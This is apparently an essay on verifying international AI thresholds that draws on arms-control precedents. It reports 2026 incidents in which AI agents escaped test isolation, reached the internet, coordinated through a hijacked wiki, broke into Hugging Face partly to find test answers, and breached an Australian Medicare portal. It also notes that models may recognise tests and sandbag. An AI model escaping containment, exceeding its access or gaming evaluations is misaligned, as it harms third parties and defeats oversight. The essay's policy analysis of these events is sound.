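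A developer planning a monitored run would report its code, data and expected FLOP to a new Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The Technical Body would then monitor it, and could request data on the model at agreed stages and pause the training if it found something alarming. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would supervise the Technical Body by unanimous decision.

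This works only if inspectors know where the chips are. The draft requires states to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into declared and monitored facilities. Governments would look for undeclared chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence, tips from insiders and short-notice "challenge" inspections. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

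The limit of 16 chips makes sense once one works out what they can do. Assume that an H100 manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, about 40% of its rated speed. Sixteen then perform 6.4 × 10^15 a second:

time to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

time to reach 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or about 18 days

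So an undeclared cluster could break the monitoring rule within three weeks, but it would need five years to train a prohibited model. Better training methods would shorten that time. If training efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 67 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, which is its most controversial provision.

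### What inspectors still could not verify

A low limit is cautious but hard to police. On the same assumptions, a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 320 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw under half a megawatt, which would hardly stand out in an industrial district. A run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period needs about 11,600 chips and 16 megawatts, which is much easier to notice. A treaty with a higher limit would let more dangerous models through, but its parties could be more confident of catching cheats.

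Scher and colleagues are frank about several other weaknesses:

- Chips cannot yet report reliably on their own use. Remote checking is at an early stage, and an owner could defeat it by simply not installing the software. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first.
- If efficiency keeps improving, ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models. The draft's authors doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.
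- Banned research leaves few physical traces. Verification would rest on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, helped by the fact that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills.
- A government could run a secret project of its own. The authors say that it is hard to predict how well the treaty's measures would prevent this.

Specialists who are more optimistic about verification agree that the tools are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, found that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or stress-tested. Even perfect knowledge of every data centre would not reveal what abilities a small model gains by training on a larger model's output.

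Checking a capability threshold therefore takes an extra step. Suppose China wants to know whether the American company in the hypothetical case has a model that doubles novices' success with a virus. The company will not send its weights to Beijing, but it could let Chinese and American experts run an agreed test together on its premises, much as American and Soviet scientists once measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites. The experts would record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors could later check it against the fingerprint of the model the company is running.

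The fingerprint would prove that the company tested the model it declared, but not that it has no stronger model elsewhere. Inspectors would need the chip records to check that, so the two kinds of checking depend on each other. MIRI's draft has a version of the capability test, in which the Technical Body may examine new models to adjust the compute limits. The body may share summaries, but the details stay secret unless its director-general decides that releasing them would reduce the danger of human extinction.

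### Two break-ins and who knew about them

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how slowly information travels even when no hostile government is trying to hide it. In the better-known case, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, began to cooperate and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to look for answers to their test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible.

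In the other case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data. The government said no personal information was involved.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and, for Australia, from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and texts.

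| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | One OpenAI team |
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Apparently nobody |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service | Its security team, which does not see the wider danger |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
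| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public, but not that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI gets an alert, makes the connection, tells Hugging Face and goes public | Everyone |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's review of past runs finds the Medicare breach | OpenAI |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | No Australian official until the next afternoon |
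| September 15 | Australian staff confirm the flaw | The agency that runs the portal |
| About September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Senior government |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | Everyone |

The two delays had different causes. Before the Hugging Face break-in, part of OpenAI had the warning signs, but the people responsible for the July response did not understand them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In the Australian case, nobody noticed for almost eight weeks, and OpenAI then waited another four weeks before writing to a generic address.

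Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on September 22, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Albanese complained about the delay and the manner of the notice. Australia's security agencies had also failed to detect the intrusion. Smalley and Greig (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI apologised on September 29 and acknowledged that it should have notified the government sooner.

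### What a shared threshold would have changed

A threshold that applied only to products on sale would have changed nothing in July, because the research model was for internal use. There was little doubt about its cyber capabilities, since OpenAI had already classed an earlier model, GPT-5.5, as High for these in April, and the research model was comparable in scale to the later GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing safeguard was a duty to contain such a model during testing.

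That duty might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its customers. In later experiments, the instructions and software of the public product cut the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. The company also calculated that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is an estimate by the company at fault, which had improved the monitoring using what it knew about the agents' actions. Still, a hundredfold reduction would be large even if it were considerably overstated.

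The agents escaped from a test designed to find out how dangerous they were, so containment that became compulsory only after a high score would come too late. The trigger has to be something the developer knows before testing begins, such as the training compute or the previous model's score.

Faster reporting would have helped Australia more than any measurement of ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning of it. If a shared agreement had set the same deadline and required notice to the affected state, Australia would have heard by August 17, 24 days sooner. That would still have been 60 days after the break-in, because a reporting deadline starts only once somebody notices the breach. A named contact on duty at all hours could have saved most of the nine days the message took to get from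 the inbox to the prime minister's office.

A report of what an OpenAI team saw in late May, about six weeks before the attack, would have been a useful warning for Hugging Face. There was no reported damage outside OpenAI at that point, so a rule about serious incidents might not have covered it. Negotiators would have to require reports of near misses too, such as when a model above a cyber threshold reaches the internet without permission. Governments would then receive many trivial reports. They might have done little with the May report, but other companies could have checked whether agents were probing their systems.

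### Who can investigate and who can only listen

Outside the United States, the European Union has the strongest powers over these companies. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model directly and require measures to reduce risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. Until then, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the Commission's AI Office could only engage with developers informally.

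Fines under the EU AI Act go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Refusing information or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself, a lawyer told The Next Web. That matters because the EU had asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The law's list of serious risks covers the main security concerns, including biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

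The summer's incidents are the first real test of these powers. Anthropic had also disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Among other things, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

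Formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The outcome is uncertain because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. The Commission may answer that the companies failed in their duty, in force since August 2025, to assess their models' risks. Lawyers dispute whether that duty covers internal testing. If it does not, the Commission, the strongest AI regulator outside the United States, has no authority over a dangerous model until its developer prepares to sell it.

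The other reason is that the Act sets no capability level at which a developer must contain a model being tested. The Commission has to argue that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, and the company can respond with its own experts. A shared threshold would reduce much of that argument to the simpler question of whether the model had crossed the threshold and whether the required controls were in place.

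The AI Office is also small. Its unit for frontier models had 36 people in the summer, according to The Next Web. They could check a company's tests and repeat some of them, but could not run a laboratory trial with hundreds of novices for each new model.

Most other bodies have far less to work with:

| Body | Access to a model | Power to order a change |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | By legal demand | Can require safeguards, restrict sales and fine |
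| United States government | Through a voluntary framework | Has used export controls to force a withdrawal |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with the developer | None |
| Australian government | None under a dedicated AI law, which it hopes to introduce in 2027 | Can investigate crimes and protect its own systems |
| US–China incident channel | None | None |
| UN Scientific Panel | None | None |

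A developer's home state can act faster than anyone else. The United States, for example, withdrew Anthropic's models in June without a treaty or a published test. But a home state acts for its own reasons, and other countries cannot count on it to act when the danger is mainly theirs.

Bodies that only receive reports are still useful if the reports are prompt and detailed. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the law requires such reports "without undue delay", but a Commission spokesperson would not say when OpenAI's arrived. The spokesperson did say that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take. The UN's panel could only ask for that precision, whereas an office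 with the power to fine can insist on it.

### Planning the response in advance

Australia received a warning and did not know what to do with it for several days. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, March 2026) had described this weakness before the summer's incidents. Company policies set out in some detail what the company will do when its own model crosses a threshold, but they contain little about how companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments should respond together if prevention fails.

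Mengesha attributes the gap to incentives. A company that slows its work or keeps an emergency team on standby pays the whole cost, while everyone benefits. A company also has more room to negotiate if nobody knows exactly what it would do in a crisis. Existing policies also treat each danger separately, so they include no plan for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory, or for a model that escapes but does nothing further.

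The paper's most interesting evidence for a shared threshold comes from experiments on climate cooperation. In these games, players lose heavily unless the group contributes enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it and understand the stakes, because each doubts that the others will contribute and so holds back. If governments behave similarly, an exact but imperfect threshold might produce more cooperation than a vague one such as "meaningful uplift". The comparison is loose, however, because negotiators could agree on an exact threshold and still not know where the real danger begins.

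Mengesha's main remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, selected by an independent panel with rotating members. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans against each other for gaps and contradictions. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios.

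To discourage empty promises, the authority could reward good plans with lighter regulation, public contracts or access to public computing. It could also require a bond that a company forfeits if its declared trigger occurs and it fails to act. Making the scenarios widely available while restricting access to the plans would partly answer the objection about secrecy.

The registry would have helped in the summer of 2026. For a scenario in which an agent breaks into a foreign government's computers, OpenAI would have had to write down whom it would tell and how soon, and Australia who would answer. Either entry would probably have exposed the problem of the public inbox. OpenAI has since adopted an internal rule that staff must pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mengesha wants companies to share rules of this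 kind. Other governments could plan around such a rule if they knew that it existed and that the company would follow it.

The scheme would be harder to run between rival states. Mengesha assumes a public authority that can reward and penalise those who file, but no such authority has power over the United States and China. Neither would reveal how it would respond if the other stole its model weights. They could still file plans for a narrower set of crises in which both are potential victims, such as an escaped agent that neither controls or a terrorist who uses a commercial model to make a virus. Each would then at least know which office to call, how soon to expect an answer and what the other was likely to do in the meantime.

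## How arms control and export control set numerical limits

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their nuclear tests below a set size, though they trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now. Governments later set numerical limits for missiles, computers and toxic chemicals. In each case, officials chose something easier to measure than danger itself. They then had to check it and decide what to do when it stopped being a good guide to the danger.

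### Nuclear tests: 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limits the yield of each underground nuclear weapons test, meaning the energy the explosion releases, to 150 kilotons. That is roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country feared the other's next generation of large warheads, and underground tests had leaked radioactive material across borders. Negotiators limited yield because warhead designs are secret.

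The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the delegations wrote the treaty text in about three weeks and left the threshold blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a quota that allowed more tests at lower yields, with one or two above 1,000 kilotons, three or four at 500, and so on. Verifying that quota would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, so the Soviet delegation favoured a single limit and left the number to the leaders.

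Accounts differ on how Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev reached 150 kilotons. An American official told Timerbaev ten years later that the US military had wanted 600, and that Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, had talked the figure down to 200 and then 150. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the American arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100, and the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Either way, the figure came from bargaining over what the armed forces would accept. The limit took almost two years to come into effect, and the United States used the time to test new warheads at yields roughly two to seven times the limit.

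Seismic stations around the world did the checking. Analysts averaged the strength of the first waves to arrive into a magnitude, then worked out the yield from a formula fitted to past explosions:

magnitude = a + b × log(yield) + correction for the site

The correction caused most of the trouble. The United States had based its formula largely on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains that the cold, solid rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits the waves strongly, so the same explosion looks much larger. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

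The values of a and b that the US government used were secret, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose b is 0.75 and the Kazakh rock adds 0.35 to the magnitude. Without a correction, a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be:

150 × 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons

In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because they did not want to miss a violation. With that smaller correction, the estimate is still about 257.

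The measurements also had random error. Officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton test had only about 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and two such tests had about 1 chance in 1,600 of both doing so. Defence officials nonetheless presented the range to Congress as room for the Soviet Union to cheat.

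From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central yield estimates above the limit. About as many American tests did too when analysts used the same method. Van der Vink directed that study, and Paine worked for a group that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so neither was a neutral observer. But the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

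The Reagan administration wanted to measure on site instead. Its CORRTEX method uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment, both countries measured an explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on September 14, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons for the Nevada test, which was over the limit, while Soviet seismologists estimated 140. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit. They were probably right, because the excess was within the method's margin of error, as van der Vink and Paine note. But the same reasoning also cleared the Soviet tests that American officials had complained about.

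New checking rules followed in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was largely a delaying tactic by officials who opposed a complete test ban. The governments replaced the checking rules but never changed the 150-kiloton limit, even as more accurate missiles made large warheads less important. The two countries carried out almost 500 explosions between 1976 and 1990.

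They also closed a dual-use gap. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions for civil engineering, and Timerbaev notes that nobody can tell a peaceful explosion from a military one. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore applied the same 150-kiloton limit to peaceful explosions. Foreign observers could attend the largest group explosions but had no access to the devices.

### Missiles: 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

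Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 because they feared that more countries would get missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. A seller cannot know what a buyer will put on a missile, so members base their export controls on how much it can carry and how far. Any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in Category I, and members promise a "strong presumption to deny" its export.

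A working group at the US Defense Department proposed these figures in 1983. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* quotes an account of the group's reasoning by Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators. A staff member at Livermore estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 300 kilometres using a map of Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles, and allowed for launchers well behind the front line and targets well beyond it. It also suggested an accuracy limit, but the main rule does not include one.

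Range and payload trade against each other, because the same rocket flies farther with less to carry. A simple calculation shows by how much:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass) − losses

range ≈ final speed² ÷ g

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. A hypothetical rocket has 2.3 tonnes of fuel, an empty weight of 0.7 tonnes, an exhaust speed of 2.3 kilometres a second, and losses of 0.45 kilometres a second to gravity and air resistance. With an 800-kilogram payload it flies about 290 kilometres, which looks legal, but with a 500-kilogram payload it flies about 410 kilometres.

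This question arose over the Chinese M-11 missile. According to the Wisconsin Project's *China’s Missile Sales to Islamabad Worry Washington*, the United States determined in 1993 that China had shipped M-11 equipment and technology to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions on ten Chinese firms. In October 1994 China accepted the American concept of "inherent capability". According to FAS, a missile counts under this concept if it has enough energy to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever performance its maker has demonstrated or advertised. In return, the United States lifted the sanctions.

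The regime has no inspectors. The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the government concerned. Members revise the technical list by consensus, usually in small steps. The 82-page *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), for example, marks changes to only one item. Members made a larger revision in 1992–93, after outside inspectors learned that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh much less than 500 kilograms. Spector (2018) explains in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that members extended the presumption of denial to any missile that the exporting government judges to be meant for such weapons. They also required a licence for missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload.

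Spector credits the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) with helping to end several programmes, including the Condor II, a joint project of Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, though changes of government and the end of the Cold War also contributed. It did not stop Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan or India from building missiles, and none of them was a member at the time. Chinese firms kept supplying missile technology after repeated government pledges. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* points out that because the MTCR is not a treaty, these transfers broke China's pledges and American laws but did not violate a treaty.

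The limits also covered machines the founders had not had in mind. A large, slow surveillance drone can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, so it fell under the same presumption as a ballistic missile. From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rule. In July 2020 it stopped waiting for them to agree and began treating some drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft. CSIS, which wants to arm American allies more freely, argues that refusing to sell drones mainly helped competitors in Turkey, Israel and China.

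### Computers: a limit that kept rising

Western governments feared that fast computers would help rivals design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. They restricted computer exports according to calculating speed, first through a Cold War committee called COCOM and from 1996 through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 members, including Russia but not China.

Government experts meet to set the limit, and any member can block a change. The limit has legal force only when governments copy it into their own law, as the European Commission (2018) did in a list that also covers the missile regime and the chemical schedules. The exporter calculates a machine's speed from its specifications and applies for a licence if it exceeds the limit.

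Until 2006, members measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They then switched to "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second.

| In use by | Computers above this speed need a licence |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 WT (new measure) |
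| 2011 | 1.5 WT |
| 2012 | 3 WT |
| 2014 | 8 WT |
| 2015 | 12.5 WT |
| 2017 | 16 WT |
| 2018 | 29 WT |
| 2023 | 70 WT |

The limit rose 95-fold in five years under the old measure and 93-fold in 17 years under the new one. It had to rise because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, as powerful enough for the US government to restrict its export. A 1997 law slowed increases in the American limit for countries such as China and Russia by requiring the president to give Congress 180 days' notice of each one. Congress did not shorten the period to 60 days until 2000.

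Members replaced the measure because it no longer distinguished specialised supercomputers from clusters of ordinary processors. The new one multiplies each processor's peak speed by a weight, 0.9 for the vector processors typical of traditional supercomputers and 0.3 for others, and adds up the results. An ordinary processor that does 12 billion calculations a second counts as 0.3 × 0.012 = 0.0036 WT, so about 208 of them reach 0.75 WT. A machine with vector processors of the same speed needs about 70.

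Neither measure stops a buyer from linking many small machines into one large one. The new measure also counts 64-bit arithmetic, which suits physics simulations, but AI training mostly uses shorter numbers. In October 2022 the United States went outside Wassenaar and set its own limits for AI chips. CFISS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* describes how other members adopted their own controls on critical technologies from 2024, as governments looked for ways to proceed without Russia.

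### Chemicals: schedules and tonnes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the only one of the four agreements with nearly worldwide membership and a permanent inspectorate. States feared nerve agents such as sarin, but many of their ingredients have peaceful uses. The treaty therefore bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is on one of the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check.

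Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva sorted chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A country may keep no more than one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medicine and defensive research. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must declare its activity above one tonne a year and is subject to inspection above ten. Schedule 3 covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, for which the declaration threshold is 30 tonnes a year and the inspection threshold is 200.

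A single negative vote blocks an ordinary amendment, but a quicker procedure applies to technical changes such as new entries on the schedules:

1. A member sends a proposal to the head of the inspectorate, who evaluates it within 60 days.
2. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the Council recommends the change and nobody objects within another 90 days, all members have accepted it.
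4. If somebody objects, the conference of all members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. The change binds every member 180 days after notice of approval.

Members left the schedules unchanged for the treaty's first 22 years, although a Soviet chemist had publicly described a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, in the 1990s. In March 2018, attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1, and Russia then proposed its own list. The Council recommended the Western proposal in January 2019, but an objection sent it to the full conference. On November 27, 2019, the conference adopted that proposal and a revised Russian one by consensus.

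The additions took effect on June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack. Ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the new entries but was not on the updated list. The general ban still made this poisoning illegal.

### What carries over to AI

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than ten years about measuring the yield of nuclear tests, even though a kiloton is the same quantity in Nevada and Kazakhstan. Uplift, the amount by which a model helps a would-be attacker, has no definition independent of the test that measures it. The main obstacle is that nobody knows a model's true uplift, whereas seismologists could calibrate their formula against explosions of known yield. Random error is a lesser obstacle. The hypothetical trial with 200 novices in each group, which estimated a doubling with a range of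 1.2 to 3.3, is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7 either way, slightly better than the official figure for seismology.

American and Chinese testers could at least calibrate against each other in an AI version of the 1988 experiment, by running the same tests on the same openly available model and comparing results. The two countries should do this before agreeing on a numerical limit. They should also settle how to treat small excesses. Documents attached to the test ban allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, and an AI agreement without such an allowance would invite accusations over borderline scores.

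One argument for the test ban, that a government could not control the measured yield of an oversized bomb, does not apply to AI. A developer can run an agreed test privately, retrain the model until it scores below the threshold, and then invite the inspectors. A model may also recognise the test and underperform without the developer's involvement.

The missile regime's concept of "inherent capability" fits AI well. Safeguards and limits on computing time restrict what a model does as sold, much as a heavy payload restricts a missile's range, and a user may be able to remove or change them. A shared threshold should therefore apply to what skilled testers can get the model to do. China accepted this reasoning for missiles, though it did so in exchange for relief from sanctions.

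*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that a condition for relaxing an AI agreement is usually either easy to verify or an accurate guide to the danger, but not both. The four older limits show the same tension. Computing speed was easy to calculate but soon became a poor guide to the danger, while the chemical treaty's ban on hostile purposes never goes out of date but is hard to check. The chemical treaty combines this general ban with a specific list, which makes it the best precedent for AI. Under a similar AI agreement, a developer whose model helped people make a virus by a route that no test covered would still have broken the general ban.

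AI compute thresholds go out of date, as Wassenaar's export limit did, but Wassenaar is a poor guide to revising them. Its members used the limit to stay ahead of rivals, so they raised it when there was no point in restricting products that anyone could buy. Help with making a dangerous virus does not become safer when every model can give it. If governments raise an AI threshold because an ability has become widely available, they should admit that they have lost control of that ability and spend more on detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders.

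All these regimes worked best while there were few producers. A country that wants a long-range missile needs engines, guidance and years of testing, so a refused export delays it. Anyone with enough storage can copy a model's weights in hours, and no government can recall the copies. There are also few frontier developers, but a limit has to apply before they release a model or someone steals it.

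The two strongest states mattered in each case. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the test ban alone. The United States designed the missile rules with its allies and then used sanctions to press China, which never joined. The first revision of the chemical treaty's schedules passed when the conference adopted the Western and Russian proposals on the same day. In a foreword to Speier's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995), the former American official Vann Van Diepen predicts that future arms control is much more likely to come from informal groups of willing states than from treaties. A group of this kind that set AI thresholds would need to include China.

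The superpowers accepted a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests after they had largely finished developing their biggest warheads, as Timerbaev acknowledges. Neither the United States nor China has finished developing frontier AI, so both will resist a limit that slows their own development more than they will resist a limit on what the public can obtain. If they agree on a limit, they should leave little time between signing the agreement and applying it. The superpowers spent almost two years testing large warheads before their limit applied, and AI developers could use a similar delay to train and release the models the threshold was meant to cover.

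## Legal routes to a shared threshold

A limit's legal form determines how soon it applies and to whom. Governments seeking a shared AI threshold could order it through the Security Council, write it into a treaty, enforce it in their own markets, recognise one another's national limits, or start with an understanding between the United States and China.

### A Security Council resolution

The closest model for a threshold that binds every state is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. In September 2003, President George W. Bush asked the Council to require all states to outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In February 2004, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on April 28, 2004.

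The resolution gives states three main duties. They must not help "non-State actors", meaning people and groups acting without a state's lawful authority, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce "appropriate effective" laws against anyone who tries. They must also guard related materials and control their export. A committee of all fifteen Council members collects reports on what each state has done.

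The Council therefore required every state to pass laws but let each write its own. It did not define what made a law "appropriate", and it set no penalty for a weak one. First reports were due within six months, but eighteen years later eight of the UN's 193 members had not sent one.

An AI version would go through these steps:

1. A permanent member drafts a text and negotiates it with the other four.
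2. The text determines that models without adequate safeguards threaten the peace, as Chapter VII requires.
3. It orders every state to make developers on its territory run a named test before release and add safeguards above a stated score.
4. The Council adopts it with nine votes and no veto.
5. States pass their laws and report to a committee.

The UN Security Council could adopt another body's threshold, just as its 2006 sanctions on North Korea used the Missile Technology Control Regime's list of controlled goods. Keeping the threshold current would be harder, because the Council's committees normally work by consensus and any of the fifteen members could hold up a change.

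Copying the focus on non-state actors would make the resolution easier for the permanent members to accept, since their own defence ministries would be exempt. A company building a model under a defence contract would probably be exempt too, because it would be acting under a state's authority.

Governments may be able to begin with the existing UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which defines "related materials" to include technology on national control lists that could help someone design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state put a model with dangerous biological abilities on its export control list, it could argue that the resolution's duties already apply to that model. This stretches the text, because the drafters were thinking of equipment and blueprints, but it would give the 1540 Committee a reason to discuss dangerous AI capabilities.

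Adoption could take weeks after a disaster or most of a year without one, and national laws would take longer. If adoption failed, the likely cause would be a veto by the United States, which opposes global governance of AI, or by Russia, which insists on national control.

### A framework convention with a technical annex

A framework convention puts lasting duties in its main text and specific numbers in an annex or later protocol that the parties can change more easily. The best precedent is the pair of treaties that protect the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits in 1987.

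Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every party six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI convention could similarly require ratification by the states that host most frontier training. That would prevent a threshold that binds only countries without developers, but it would let the United States block the convention by not ratifying it.

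Several proposals need a treaty of this kind. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes its numbers as guesses. It suggests that such details might be settled outside the treaty, just as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty left inspection details to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would give oversight to a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. MIRI's draft gives Executive Council members a veto over its technical body. This would reassure Washington and Beijing, but either could use the veto to block an update.

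There is some Chinese interest in a UN convention. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a system centred on the UN and attributes weak cooperation to fragmentation. The report had one Chinese co-leader and one from Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the model developer MiniMax. Their involvement suggests that Chinese companies would recognise the general design, though the report does not commit the Chinese government to it.

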